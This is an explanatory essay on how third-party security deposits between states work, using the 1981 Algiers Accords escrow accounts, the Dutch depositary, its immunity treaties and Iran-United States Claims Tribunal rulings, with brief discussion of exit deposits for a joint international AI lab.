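# Who can hold a state's security deposit: the 1981 Algiers Accords escrow, its successors, and an international AI lab

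## What a deposit held by a third party has to do

A security deposit between states is money that one state leaves with a third party, which pays it to another state if the first breaks a promise or owes damages. Such deposits are rare. The best documented one comes from the Algiers Accords, the declarations of 19 January 1981 that ended the Iran hostage crisis. Under the Accords, $1 billion of Iranian money went into a Security Account at a Dutch bank to pay American claims against Iran. Mark Feldman, the State Department lawyer who drafted the claims agreement, called the fund "unprecedented in international claims practice" in *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022), an oral history from ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Iran's lawyers later complained that no state in international litigation had ever had to give such a guarantee. Their argument is recorded in *Decision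 No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, the arbitral body in The Hague that decides the claims. Members of agreements on advanced artificial intelligence might one day post similar deposits, which they would lose if they left in breach.

A creditor who wins in a domestic court and isn't paid can send in a bailiff, but a state that wins against another state cannot. The Accords (Government of Algeria, *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria*, 1981) let the winner of an award enforce it in the courts of any nation, but only "in accordance with its laws", and those laws protect most of a foreign state's property. The United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property, adopted in 2004, sets out the usual limits. After a judgment, a court may seize a foreign state's property if that state has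 consented, if it has earmarked the property for that claim, or if the property is used commercially and is in the court's own country. Otherwise, a state that loses and refuses to pay can generally keep its money.

A deposit gets round this only if the right party holds it. If the promising state keeps the money at home, the other state has to trust it to hand the money over, which is the promise it doubted to begin with. If the other state holds the money, the depositing state has to worry that its rival will find a pretext to keep it. The United States and Iran faced this problem in the last days of the hostage crisis. As Feldman tells it in the ADST interview, Washington wanted no assets to reach Iran until the hostages had left Iranian airspace, and Tehran wanted to be sure that the assets would follow promptly once they had. Neither would go first, but having a third party hold the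 money could satisfy both.

### The parties and the four jobs

In a hypothetical case, an upstream state promises its downstream neighbour to leave a shared river undammed for ten years, and puts up $100 million as security. The upstream state is the *depositor*, which may lose the money. The downstream state is the *beneficiary*, which collects from the deposit if the depositor owes it money or breaks the promise. Any third party that holds the money is a *custodian*, whatever its legal form.

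Two institutions can share custody. A central bank in a third country, the *depositary*, might hold the $100 million in an account in the name of a fourth country's central bank, the *escrow agent*. The depositary pays only when the escrow agent tells it to, so neither bank can move the money alone. The Algiers Accords used this arrangement, with Algeria's central bank as escrow agent.

The *release rule* sets out who must state what before the custodian pays out the money or returns it. For the river, it might require three arbitrators to certify in writing that the upstream state has built a dam and that the neighbour has lost a specific sum. A good release rule also covers the case where nobody certifies anything, for example by having the custodian return the $100 million to the depositor after ten years.

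The 1981 rule for the hostages' release covered both the transfer of the escrowed assets and their return. Once the Algerian government certified that the 52 Americans had safely left Iran, the escrow agent would order the transfer. Until then, either side could call off the deal on 72 hours' notice. The assets would go back to the United States if Iran gave notice, or if the United States gave notice and the 72 hours passed without a certificate.

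Any deposit held by a third party needs someone to keep the money, someone to decide when the depositor has lost it, someone to pay it out, and someone to replenish the deposit.

Keeping the money is ordinary banking with unusual restrictions. The keeper has to stay solvent and hold the assets where neither party can easily get at them. An exchange of notes between the Netherlands and the United States barred the depositary of the Security Account from investing the funds in either the United States or Iran (*Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden*, 1981, in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series).

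Deciding whether the depositor has forfeited the money is a judicial task, and its difficulty depends on what the depositor promised. An honest observer can quickly check whether 52 people have left a country. But two competent engineers may disagree about whether a low weir with a sluice gate counts as a dam, and two governments with $100 million at stake will. A bank has no special skill at settling such disputes and has good commercial reasons to stay out of them.

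Payment is mostly clerical work, but a transfer can stall even when everyone has agreed to it. On the night of 19 January 1981, American banks hesitated over transfers worth billions because some telex codes had not come through properly. Feldman phoned the State Department's operations centre at about two in the morning and overheard President Carter telling the New York Fed's lawyer to take a nap while Carter dealt with the problem.

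The depositor must refill the account, a duty called *replenishment*, because the other parties have no reason to do it. Suppose the arbitrators award the downstream state $30 million for a first breach, and the account drops to $70 million. If the agreement sets a minimum of $90 million, the upstream state now owes the account $20 million, just when it most resents the arrangement. The custodian can send a reminder but cannot make a sovereign state pay, so replenishment brings back the difficulty that the deposit was meant to remove.

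The 1981 settlement divided these jobs among four parties. A Dutch depositary kept the money, the Tribunal in The Hague decided what Iran owed, Algeria's central bank ordered payments as escrow agent, and Iran had to refill the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Other designs give one institution two or three of the jobs. Either way, it helps to consider each job separately, since a bank that is good at keeping money may be unsuited to deciding who should receive it.

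### Why the money needs immunity from attachment

Attachment is a court order that seizes or freezes property so that a creditor can collect from it. A large sum in a known account is an obvious target when it belongs to a state with other debts. Iran's assets in the United States were one such target. On 19 December 1979 the US Treasury allowed private claimants to sue Iranian entities and to attach frozen Iranian assets before judgment, and hundreds of suits followed. According to Feldman, the claimants wanted a place in the queue in case the government later let them collect. If the depositor's other creditors can attach a deposit, the beneficiary's protection depends on where it ranks among them.

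General law covers part of the danger. The United Nations convention does not let courts treat a central bank's property as commercial property. American law is narrower on its face: the U.S. Code, in *28 USC 1611*, protects the property of a foreign central bank that the bank holds "for its own account". A central bank that acts as depositary or escrow agent holds the money for somebody else, so a determined creditor would at least have an argument. (The same section separately protects international organisations that the President has designated, which gives them a different kind of cover from a central bank's.)

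The convention also lets courts seize property that a state has earmarked for the claim before them, and a deposit is earmarked almost by definition. A beneficiary no longer willing to wait for the release rule to be met might instead ask a sympathetic court to seize the deposit.

The founders of a deposit need to write their own protection. *Immunity from attachment* is legal protection that stops courts and creditors from seizing the money. The Dutch-American notes of July 1981 gave it to the funds in the Security Account and to any funds that the depositary placed with other banks. A bank that holds half a billion dollars lends the money on, and without the second protection a creditor could seize it at those other banks.

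The notes in the Tractatenblad protected the institutions as well as the money. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, which managed the depositary, could not be sued in either country over the presence of the funds in the Netherlands or over anything it did or failed to do in that role, except where the agreements themselves allowed it. A parallel treaty with Algeria, in the Tractatenblad (1981), gave the escrow agent similar immunity in Dutch courts. Without such protection, the losing side could sue a custodian for following the release rule, or a foreign judge could order it to do the opposite. A bank would seem to have little reason to take the job on those terms.

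All of this binds only the states that sign the treaty. A court in a country that hasn't signed may rule differently, which is one reason it matters where the custodian keeps its assets.

### Security for payment and forfeiture

A deposit can serve as *security for payment* or be subject to *forfeiture*. In the river example, suppose the upstream state builds its dam and the neighbour's farmers lose a harvest worth $30 million. If the deposit is security for payment, the neighbour proves the loss and collects $30 million. The rest still belongs to the upstream state and returns to it when the agreement ends. If the agreement provides for forfeiture, the upstream state loses the deposit as a penalty for building the dam. The neighbour might then collect the full $100 million, even if it lost only $30 million or nothing.

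Under the Accords, the "sole purpose" of the 1981 Security Account is to secure and pay claims against Iran, and whatever remains after the last award goes back to Iran. In its 2000 decision, the Tribunal stated that all the funds in the account belong to Iran. Iran argued in that case that having to refill the account to $500 million, when the remaining claims came to much less, would punish it for nothing. The Tribunal held Iran to the $500 million anyway, observing that the two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank over time but had not. Iran's objection is understandable, but the requirement is not forfeiture. A state that must leave money in an account still owns it, though it loses the use of it for some years.

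International law provides much more clearly for a deposit that compensates for damage than for one that is forfeited as a penalty. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state that breaks an obligation must compensate for the damage it has caused. In *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, a proposal to the UN's International Law Commission, Paparinskis (2024) expects further work on those rules to confirm that they do not permit punitive damages. A beneficiary therefore cannot count on a tribunal to add a penalty on its own. Paparinskis leaves room for special rules that displace the general ones, and a forfeiture clause would presumably be one of these, but the states would have to write it in advance and name the sum and the act that triggers its loss.

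A joint AI lab is a proposed institution in which several states develop advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes one version, in which several governments would sponsor and meaningfully oversee a project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A member can stay long enough to learn what the others know and then leave to use that knowledge alone. A member that did this would forfeit its exit deposit.

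A deposit that only secures payment of damages would do little about a member that leaves with a head start. The remaining members would have to prove how many dollars the head start had cost them while its consequences were still unfolding. Fixing the sum beforehand avoids that calculation. The whole amount also has to be in the account before the state leaves, because a state that has left for good will not replenish it.

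The rule for releasing the deposit would have to distinguish permitted withdrawal from breach. Draft treaties to limit AI development, which face the same exit problem as a joint lab, generally let a member leave if it gives notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends allowing withdrawal only for extraordinary events, with four months' notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. A deposit attached to such terms could punish only a state that skipped the notice or refused the certification.

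The 2025 draft also suggests something close to a forfeitable deposit in kind. States could move key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Destruction would impose a loss on the state that left but give a beneficiary no money to collect. The penalty would also apply to any withdrawal, even one with proper notice, a harsher rule than most states would accept for a cash deposit.

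### Four positions on the custodian

A neutral state's central bank could hold such deposits, as Iran and the United States chose in 1981. So could the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which central banks own and use as their own bank. The World Bank could instead hold the money in a trust fund as *limited trustee*, transferring it as another body decides. Sceptics argue that no custodian is safe from a great power, because a government may freeze by decree what no court is allowed to attach. The law gives this view some support. Janig explains in *State Immunity from Non-Judicial Measures of Constraint* that lawyers have traditionally discussed state immunity as protection from courts, and that scholars have only recently begun to ask whether it also protects a state's property from foreign governments and legislatures. The question has become more pressing since governments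 immobilised around €300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank.

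## How the 1981 settlement moved Iranian money through neutral banks

On 4 November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its diplomats hostage. Ten days later, as Iran threatened to withdraw its money from the United States, President Carter froze all property of the Iranian government and its central bank within American jurisdiction. American companies with claims against Iran then sued and obtained court attachments over part of the frozen money. Washington's other efforts included a case at the International Court of Justice and a failed military rescue, according to a Justice Department account of the crisis. The two countries had broken off diplomatic relations, and both asked Algeria to act as go-between. The Algiers Accords were declarations by the Algerian government, to which Iran and the United States each adhered.

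Most of the frozen Iranian assets were in three places. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) held gold, securities and cash, and American banks held deposits at their overseas and domestic branches. The assets at the New York Fed and the overseas branches moved in January 1981, in exchange for the hostages. The domestic deposits, which were subject to the court attachments, did not move until August, when half of them went into the Security Account.

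### January 1981: an exchange through the Bank of England

The US government, the New York Fed, the Algerian central bank and Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, signed an Escrow Agreement for the January transfer. The agreement, which accompanies the Government of Algeria's declarations, required the New York Fed to sell Iran's US government securities at the average market price of the previous three business days. The New York Fed then had to send the proceeds to the Bank of England, along with Iran's other securities and its gold. The overseas branches' deposits also went to London through the New York Fed. The Bank of England credited everything to accounts in the name of the Algerian central bank, the escrow agent. The parties had fixed the required total at $7.955 billion, including 1.63 million ounces of gold at an agreed value of $940 million.

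Once the full amount had arrived, the Bank of England would notify the Algerian central bank, which would notify the governments. Iran then had to let the 52 Americans leave immediately. The assets would be released when Algeria certified that the Americans had left. Both governments had to trust Algeria instead of taking each other's word.

The Bank of England, which did not sign the Escrow Agreement, worked under a separate Technical Arrangement with the Algerian central bank and the New York Fed. The New York Fed promised in that document to cover any loss the Bank of England suffered in the role. Iran was not a party to the arrangement, and its lawyers later argued that Iran was therefore not bound by the clause that put $3.667 billion under the New York Fed's sole direction.

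That $3.667 billion was the largest of three shares. On the Algerian central bank's instructions, the Bank of England sent it to New York to repay loans made to Iran. It kept another $1.418 billion in London for Iran's other debts to American banks. The remainder, about $2.87 billion, was due to Bank Markazi at once. Nearly two-thirds of the January money therefore went to Iran's bank creditors or stayed in London to await their claims.

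### The two Dollar Accounts

The $3.667 billion was for syndicated loans, which several banks make together, when the lenders included an American bank. It covered the unpaid principal and the interest up to 31 December 1980. The New York Fed paid the lenders on instructions from the US Treasury. The parties came to call this money Dollar Account No. 1, originally the name of the London account it came from.

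Dollar Account No. 2 was the $1.418 billion that stayed at the Bank of England. It covered Iran's other debts to American banks, any shortfall in Dollar Account No. 1, and disputes over how much the banks owed Iran on its own deposits. The Bank of England could pay from it only when the Algerian central bank said so. The Algerian central bank, for its part, needed either a sum that Bank Markazi and the creditor bank had both certified or a sum that arbitrators had fixed. If the two banks could not agree within 30 days, either could go to arbitration, and the Tribunal in The Hague would hear the dispute if they could not agree on a panel within another 30. Anything left after the last dispute would go to Bank Markazi. (The governments later chose a different ending. In a settlement before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996), they agreed to move the remaining balance into the Security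 Account.)

The Accords contained no such rule for money left over in Dollar Account No. 1. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986), a little over $4 million remained after the New York Fed repaid the loans that the parties had identified. The banks that handled payments for the syndicates then began sending money back, because they found that Iran had paid some of the non-American lenders directly before the settlement. With interest, the balance reached $399 million at the end of 1983 and $485 million by March 1986.

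The American negotiators had anticipated this problem and drafted a "pourover" clause that would have moved any surplus from Dollar Account No. 1 into No. 2, where the rule for leftovers would have eventually returned it to Iran. But the clause was part of a longer set of technical clarifications, which Iran refused to sign for reasons unrelated to the clause. On 20 January 1981, Bank Markazi nevertheless sent the New York Fed a telex containing the pourover instruction. The United States treated the telex as void because Iran had rejected the rest of the package. The US Treasury gave the New York Fed instructions that same day that also assumed a pourover, but reversed them ten days later. Bank Markazi withdrew its telex ten months after sending it, and the two sides never agreed on a pourover, though each had accepted one at some point.

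Iran asked the Tribunal for the surplus in October 1982, in Case A15(I:G). The United States acknowledged Iran's interest in the money but argued that nothing in the Accords obliged it to send the money back, and that the parties would have to negotiate a new agreement. It relied on a last-minute addition to the Escrow Agreement, in which the parties resolved to work in good faith on any difficulty in carrying out that agreement. It also argued that repayment should wait until all the claims had been satisfied.

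The Tribunal rejected most of this in August 1986. It reasoned that the money in each account could be used only for that account's specific purpose. The surplus in Dollar Account No. 1 therefore had no permitted use, and both governments had conceded at the hearing that nobody had intended the New York Fed to hold it forever. In the Accords, the United States had promised to restore Iran's financial position, as far as possible, to what it had been before the freeze, and the Tribunal held that keeping money with no permitted use would break that promise. It read the good-faith sentence as restating a duty that applies to every treaty, so the sentence gave neither side a veto. The Tribunal did not order payment yet. It told the governments to negotiate how much to hold back for outstanding claims, and let either return after four months if they failed to agree.

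They largely agreed on the amount. American banks registered $56.7 million in claims, nearly half of it for "January interest". The Accords had provided for interest on the syndicated loans only up to 31 December 1980, but the money moved on 20 January, leaving nineteen days in dispute. The United States raised the total to $63 million because the loans carried higher interest than the account had earned. Iran denied that it owed any of these claims from the account but accepted the reserve to get the rest quickly.

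By January 1987, pro-Iranian groups were holding Americans hostage in Lebanon, and senior Iranian officials had made statements about them. That month the United States told the Tribunal that some would now see repayment as a surrender to Iran's demands. It asked the Tribunal to rule that the transfer had nothing to do with the hostages and to put the money in a trust account until further order. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award* (1987), issued on 4 May, agreed that there was no link to the hostages but refused the trust account. It ordered the United States to have everything above $63 million, plus the interest on that reserve, transferred immediately to Bank Markazi's account at the Bank of England. Iran's lawyer had said at the hearing a year before, "Give us back our money; we will give you a release," and in return for the transfer the award released the United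 States and the New York Fed from all claims over how they had run the account until then.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds* reported that the account then held $520 million and that the New York Fed would keep $66 million of it for creditors. The $454 million had arrived in London by 15 May, according to an Iranian news agency report carried in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Iran had waited about four and a half years since filing its claim.

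A one-line rule for leftover money might have saved most of that time. The choice of account holder mattered too. The Tribunal contrasted Dollar Account No. 1, which was subject to one party's decisions alone, with the two accounts that the Algerian central bank held in escrow. Repayment from New York required the US government to act, and it had to defend that act at home during another hostage crisis. An escrow agent in Algiers following a written rule would have had much less to explain.

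### August 1981: the Dutch depositary and the Security Account

The Iranian deposits at branches inside the United States were harder to move, because American companies had attached them. On 19 January 1981 Carter revoked the Treasury licences that had allowed the attachments and ordered the holders of the money to send it to the New York Fed. President Reagan ratified the orders in February and suspended the companies' claims in American courts. Dames & Moore, one of the claimants, challenged the measures, but the Supreme Court upheld them in July.

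The outcome depended partly on a precaution the Treasury had taken in 1979. It had made the licences revocable at any time, as Bryson, Bolton, Wallace and colleagues (1989) recount in *United States of America, Appellant v. Sperry Corporation and Sperry World Trade*, a government brief to the Supreme Court. The Court held that the attachments had always been subordinate to the President's power, so cancelling them took no property from the companies. Without that precaution, the government might have owed compensation to every company whose attachment it had cancelled. The United States had to clear its own citizens' claims off the Iranian deposits before any neutral bank could hold them as security.

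The Accords gave the parties 30 days to arrange the Security Account with a central bank, but they took almost seven months. The Accords allowed the Bank of England to hold the account temporarily if necessary, but the Security Account money never went to London. The parties settled instead on De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, which agreed to manage a separate bank, the N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, as depositary. The Dutch-American notes in the Tractatenblad, which also gave the money its immunity from attachment, limited the depositary's function to carrying out these agreements, so it had no other customers whose losses could endanger the account.

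Four banks signed the Technical Agreement on 17 August 1981: the Algerian central bank as escrow agent, the N.V. Settlement Bank as depositary, Bank Markazi for Iran, and the New York Fed as fiscal agent of the United States, meaning it handles the government's payments. De Nederlandsche Bank had a parallel agreement. The Tribunal was not a party, although its awards triggered the arrangement. Under a clause that the Tribunal quoted in its 2000 decision, neither the escrow agent nor the depositary is bound by any Tribunal ruling that harms its rights under the agreement. Anyone suing the depositary under the agreement must do so in Amsterdam.

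As soon as the four had signed, the United States transferred $2.038 billion to the depositary. The Technical Agreement divided the Security Account into three, and the money passed through them in order:

- **Account A** received the deposits from the American branches. The depositary moved half of what came in to Account B and sent the other half to Iran, until Account B held $1 billion. Everything after that went to Iran.
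- **Account B** held the security itself. The depositary pays awards from this account, and the $500 million minimum applies to it.
- **Account C** collects the interest on Account B. Iran cannot simply withdraw it, but may use it to refill Account B, as the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Case A/1* (1982) established.

The halving rule worked almost exactly as the negotiators might have hoped. Half of the first $2 billion went to Iran and half to Account B, which filled it. The last $38 million went entirely to Iran, bringing its total to $1.038 billion. The rule also shared the risk that the American banks would hand over less than expected. If they had handed over only $1.4 billion, Iran and the Security Account would each have received $700 million.

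The two transfers moved about $10 billion out of American control. Iran was due a little under $4 billion of it directly, and the rest paid or secured Iran's debts. Iran must maintain the Security Account until the Tribunal's president certifies to the Algerian central bank that Iran has satisfied every award.

### From an award to a claimant's bank

Sperry, an American computer company, was among the early claimants paid from the account. In the 1970s, Sperry and a subsidiary leased computer systems to the Iranian government and processed data for it. In July 1980 they sued Iran in Washington for $18 million, and in October they attached Iranian assets they valued at $7 million. The Accords cancelled the attachment and moved the dispute to The Hague, where the two companies filed a claim in January 1982.

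Sperry and Iran settled that July for $2.8 million. A private settlement could not draw on the Security Account by itself, so they asked the Tribunal to record it as an award. The Tribunal did so on 14 September 1982 and ordered payment out of the account. Bryson and colleagues describe how the money then moves:

1. The Tribunal notifies the Algerian central bank of the award.
2. The Algerian central bank notifies the Dutch depositary.
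3. The depositary transfers the amount of the award to the New York Fed.
4. The New York Fed pays the claimant, after taking a deduction for the US government.

In Sperry's case the New York Fed took 2 per cent, or $56,000, and paid the company $2,744,000.

The escrow agent has little freedom in this chain. The Tribunal observed in 1982 that the Algerian central bank may not act outside its written instructions, so it cannot reopen an award it finds unfair or withhold payment because relations with Washington have soured. The depositary does not need to read the award and judge its merits. No step requires Iran's consent to payment. Iran agreed to Sperry's settlement, but a company that won a contested case would be paid by the same route, even if Iran objected.

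The US government, unlike Iran, was part of the payment chain. Claimants never dealt with the Dutch bank, and every payment passed through the New York Fed. The Treasury introduced the 2 per cent deduction in June 1982, before the New York Fed had paid any award, to recover what the government spent on the claims. This spending included half the Tribunal's expenses and half the depositary's fees. By 1985 the government's share of the cost of running the Security Account was $900,000 a year.

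Sperry sued over the deduction and at first won, because a court found that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. Congress responded in 1985 with a statute that set the charge at 1.5 per cent of the first $5 million of an award and 1 per cent of the rest. It applied the new rates retroactively, and Sperry got $14,000 back. The company continued to challenge the charge, arguing that it took property without compensation.

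In *United States v. Sperry Corporation* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the charge as a reasonable fee for a service. The justices reasoned that the Accords had given Sperry an award that the courts of any nation could enforce and that it could collect in the United States. Without the Accords, they reasoned, the company could not have been sure of winning a judgment or of collecting readily on one. Sperry received less than the $18 million it had originally asked for, but it did not have to search for Iranian property in foreign courts to get its money.

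### Who did which job

The settlement created four separate pots of money, and the parties shared out the jobs of keeping, deciding, paying and refilling differently for each.

| Pot of money | Keeps the money | Decides when it is due | Orders payment | Refills it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January escrow ($7.955 billion) | Bank of England | Algerian government, by certifying that the hostages had left | Algerian central bank | Nobody |
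| Dollar Account No. 1 ($3.667 billion) | New York Fed | US Treasury, for the agreed class of loans | US Treasury | Nobody, though No. 2 could cover a shortfall |
| Dollar Account No. 2 ($1.418 billion) | Bank of England | Bank Markazi and the creditor bank together, or arbitrators | Algerian central bank | Nobody |
| Security Account ($1 billion) | N.V. Settlement Bank, under Dutch central bank management | The Tribunal | Algerian central bank | Iran |

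Dollar Account No. 1 is the only account in which a single government's institutions held the money, decided what was due and ordered payment. It is also the only one whose surplus Iran needed arbitration to recover. One case cannot prove much, particularly since this account also had no rule for surplus funds. But the American officials who held the surplus never denied that it should eventually go back to Iran, and returning it still took years.

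The Security Account was the only account that anyone had to refill. The others had fixed purposes and were no longer needed once the hostages were home or the banks had been paid. Nobody knew in 1981 how many awards the Tribunal would make against Iran or how long it would take, so the negotiators could not be confident that any single sum would last. They settled on a large opening balance and a minimum of half that amount.

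### Only Iran paid in

The Tribunal hears claims in both directions. Iranian citizens can bring claims against the United States, and each government can bring certain claims against the other. The Security Account, however, pays only awards against Iran, and the United States deposited nothing to secure awards against itself.

In 1976 Iran's environment department paid the US Environmental Protection Agency about $255,000 in advance for a joint project, which ended in 1979. In an early win for Iran, the Tribunal awarded it $218,666 of that money in January 1984, with 10 per cent simple interest from March 1980. The agency still had $233,447 of the advance in a trust account, roughly $65,000 short of the award plus interest, and American officials had to work out whether any fund could legally pay the difference.

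GAO (1984), the audit office of the US Congress, noted that the Accords made no specific provision for paying awards against the United States. It concluded that a standing fund for court judgments could be used, although the law behind the fund referred to a "foreign court or tribunal" and the Tribunal was arguably neither. GAO added that the Attorney General would first have to certify that payment was in the interest of the United States. Congress had included that requirement partly to prevent automatic payment of judgments that American officials considered improper.

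An American company with an award could therefore collect from a Dutch bank on an Algerian bank's instructions, and no Iranian official could stop the payment. To collect the balance of its own award, Iran needed approval from a cabinet member of the government that had lost the case. Iran could still have tried to enforce the award in other countries' courts, though that is difficult.

In the case that the Tribunal decided in 2000, Iran's lawyers argued that because the United States had given no matching security, the arbitrators should read Iran's obligations narrowly and avoid widening this imbalance. The United States replied that the two sides had struck a careful balance in 1981. It had accepted the Security Account, with Iran's duty to refill it, in place of the freeze, the attachments and every other restraint on Iranian property then in force.

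The history gives the American reply some force. A month before the settlement, in a note of 21 December 1980, Iran had itself offered to deposit a cash guarantee of $1 billion with the Algerian government and to keep it from ever falling below $500 million. Both figures went into the Accords. Iran made the offer under pressure, though, with its foreign assets frozen for over a year and American creditors queuing up to seize them. (It was of course applying considerable pressure of its own.)

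This bargaining position explains why only Iran's money went into the deposit. That money was already in American banks, so the United States did not have to persuade Iran to find $1 billion and send it abroad. Iran only had to agree that some of the money would be held in the Netherlands on its way back. This made the account easy to fill, so the case offers little evidence about whether a state would pay a similar sum out of its own treasury. Governments that negotiate a deposit without holding each other's money would have to raise it from their own budgets, and each would have good reason to ask what the others were contributing.

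## The case for a neutral central bank

The Dutch arrangement is the best evidence that a central bank in a third country can hold a deposit between hostile states. The depositary has existed for 45 years, and American claimants have collected large sums from a government that had no diplomatic relations with their own. A host state can also pass laws to help a deposit held in its territory, which a private bank cannot do.

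### Three treaties in five weeks

The Accords asked for a "mutually agreeable" central bank, which did not have to be neutral in any wider sense. They set a deadline of 19 July 1981 for moving the money. The request reached the Netherlands only in May, according to *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (van Agt, 1982), a letter from the Dutch foreign minister to parliament. On 9 July the Dutch government allowed De Nederlandsche Bank to set up a company for the purpose, through a royal decree in the official gazette (Staatsblad, 1981). The Netherlands concluded treaties with the United States on 10 July, Algeria on 13 July and Iran on 13 August.

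The American and Iranian treaties provide most of the legal protection. They confine the account to its sole purpose and grant the immunities from attachment and lawsuits. They also keep creditors from using foreign courts to get around those immunities, as the text in the Tractatenblad shows. A creditor might sue the depositary in Texas and win, but the Netherlands has promised not to enforce the judgment. The banks can also send a lawyer to court to claim immunity without waiving it by appearing.

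Each treaty binds only the Netherlands and one other state. American courts were the obvious danger, since hundreds of companies had sued Iran there. But without the treaty with Iran, a court in Tehran could have ordered De Nederlandsche Bank to hand the money back. The treaty with Algeria covers only the escrow agent's immunity in Dutch courts. If the Algerian central bank sues there, it must face counterclaims arising from the same facts.

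The Iranian treaty, also in the Tractatenblad, goes further than the American one by protecting the money from the enforcement of judgments as well as from attachment. A creditor with a final judgment might have tried to exploit this difference in an American court. The Iranian treaty also adds a clause on paying private settlements from the account. It leaves the limits on investment to the banks' agreement, whereas the American treaty rules out investing in the United States or Iran.

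The Raad van State (1982), which advises the Dutch government on legislation, noticed the discrepancies over settlements and investment and asked what they would mean for De Nederlandsche Bank. Van Agt replied that they would mean nothing in practice, because the banks' agreement already restricted investment and the clause on settlements only recorded Iran's side of an argument that was before the Tribunal. He was probably right, but a custodian that takes slightly different instructions from two rivals depends on the differences never mattering. The Dutch had intended to merge the treaties into a broader one within a few months, but a Tractatenblad text consulted in December 2025 shows the American treaty still in force.

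A treaty between governments might not stop a creditor from sending a bailiff to the depositary with an attachment order, so the Dutch government restricted the bailiffs directly. Staatsblad's *Besluit van 13 juli 1981, houdende een verbod aan de deurwaarders* (1981) forbade them to serve papers for attachments of the money or for claims over its presence in the Netherlands. In October, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 28 oktober 1981, houdende een verbod aan de deurwaarders* (1981) imposed a similar ban for claims against the Algerian central bank.

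The depositary is accountable despite its immunities. The four banks that signed the Technical Agreement waived their immunity for lawsuits among themselves in the agreed courts, in a clause that appears in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *United States v. Iran, Case A28* (2000). Bank Markazi could therefore sue the depositary in Amsterdam for mishandling the account, but the waiver did not let outsiders, such as an American oil company with a grievance against Iran, do the same.

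### What a separate bank added

De Nederlandsche Bank could have opened the account on its own books, as the Bank of England had done in January. Using a separate company instead kept the deposit apart from the central bank's other business, which can lose money. De Nederlandsche Bank lost almost €3.2 billion in 2024 and €967 million in 2025, according to its annual report (DNB, 2026). Those losses reduce its own reserves but not the Security Account.

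The separation also limits what De Nederlandsche Bank can do as the parent. It owns all the shares in the company but leaves the company out of its consolidated accounts; its reason is that outside parties control the company entirely. Iran and the United States had to trust Dutch central bankers to follow written instructions competently, but did not have to trust them to make policy about the money.

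The subsidiary could not replace the treaties. De Nederlandsche Bank supplied its management, so a creditor would have sued the parent as well, and the immunities had to cover both. The subsidiary also had only €9 million in equity at the end of 2024, about 2 per cent of the minimum balance Iran is supposed to keep in the account. If a lawsuit cost it more than that, someone else would have to pay, and the 1981 agreements did not settle who.

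### Case A/1: the gaps in the agreement

The drafters had also failed to settle who would get the interest and who would pay the depositary's fee. The two governments took all these questions to the Tribunal, which answered them in August 1982.

The dispute over interest involved the most money. At 10 per cent, for example, $1 billion earns $100 million a year. Iran wanted the interest paid out as it accrued. It argued that the money was Iranian, that it had never agreed to leave more than $1 billion in the account, and that nobody could impose a financial commitment on a sovereign state without its explicit consent. The United States wanted the interest to stay in the account and help pay awards, which it said was normal banking practice. It read the $1 billion as a limit only on the opening balance.

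The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found no clear answer in the text and no common intention between the two governments. It reasoned that since they had specified so many technical details, they would have specified this one too if they had agreed on it. Iran pointed to an American offer of August 1981 that would have credited the interest to Iran, but the arbitrators refused to consider a confidential settlement proposal. Banking custom was little help either, since commercial parties would normally have written a clearer contract.

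The arbitrators fell back on the purpose of the agreements, which they saw as a careful balance between Iran's rights in its assets and the leverage that the freeze and the attachments had given the Americans. To avoid favouring either side, they left the interest in Account C. It would stay there until the Security Account closed and Iran received it, unless the governments agreed otherwise.

Iran does not need American consent to refill the security from Account C. If awards reduced the main balance to $450 million, Iran could transfer $50 million from Account C instead of depositing new money. This also helps the claimants, because the interest goes toward awards when the main balance runs low. At least one arbitrator dissented.

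The dispute over interest was partly about who owned the deposit. The United States said that describing the money as Iranian property was misleading. It argued that Iran was entitled only to whatever remained after the last award, and that American claimants had held attachments over the money before the account existed. The Tribunal called Iran the "owner", in quotation marks, and said there was a contractual lien on the funds, which is a right to be paid out of property that belongs to someone else. In its 2000 decision, the Tribunal said more bluntly that the money was Iran's.

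The account depends so heavily on the treaty immunities because Iran owns the deposit. A deposit owned outright by the custodian would be less exposed to the depositor's other creditors, but few states would transfer $1 billion on those terms.

A smaller dispute was over who should pay the depositary's fee. The depositary received $150,000 a month, or 0.18 per cent a year on a balance of $1 billion, and could keep none of what the money earned. Iran argued that the United States should pay the whole fee, because the account served only American claimants and because Washington had promised in January to cover the Bank of England's expenses. The Tribunal split the fee equally, reasoning that the United States had made that promise in different circumstances, when Iran was not a party to the arrangement with the Bank. The two governments already shared the Tribunal's expenses equally, and the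 arbitrators regarded the account as part of the same system. They added that Iran also benefited from the account, which paid off its debts and earned it interest.

Under the Technical Agreement, the New York Fed pays its half of the depositary's fee on demand, but the depositary can deduct Iran's half from the interest before crediting the rest. A depositor that turns against the arrangement therefore cannot cut off the custodian's funding by refusing to pay, at least while the deposit earns enough interest to cover the depositor's share.

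Iran also wanted the United States alone to compensate the Dutch banks for any losses. To protect the banks, the Tribunal instead made both governments liable "jointly and severally", which lets the banks recover the whole loss from either government. If a lawsuit cost the banks $10 million, they could collect the full sum from the United States, which would then have to pursue Iran for a share. The Tribunal put off deciding how the governments would divide a loss, and whether the one at fault should pay more, until a loss occurred.

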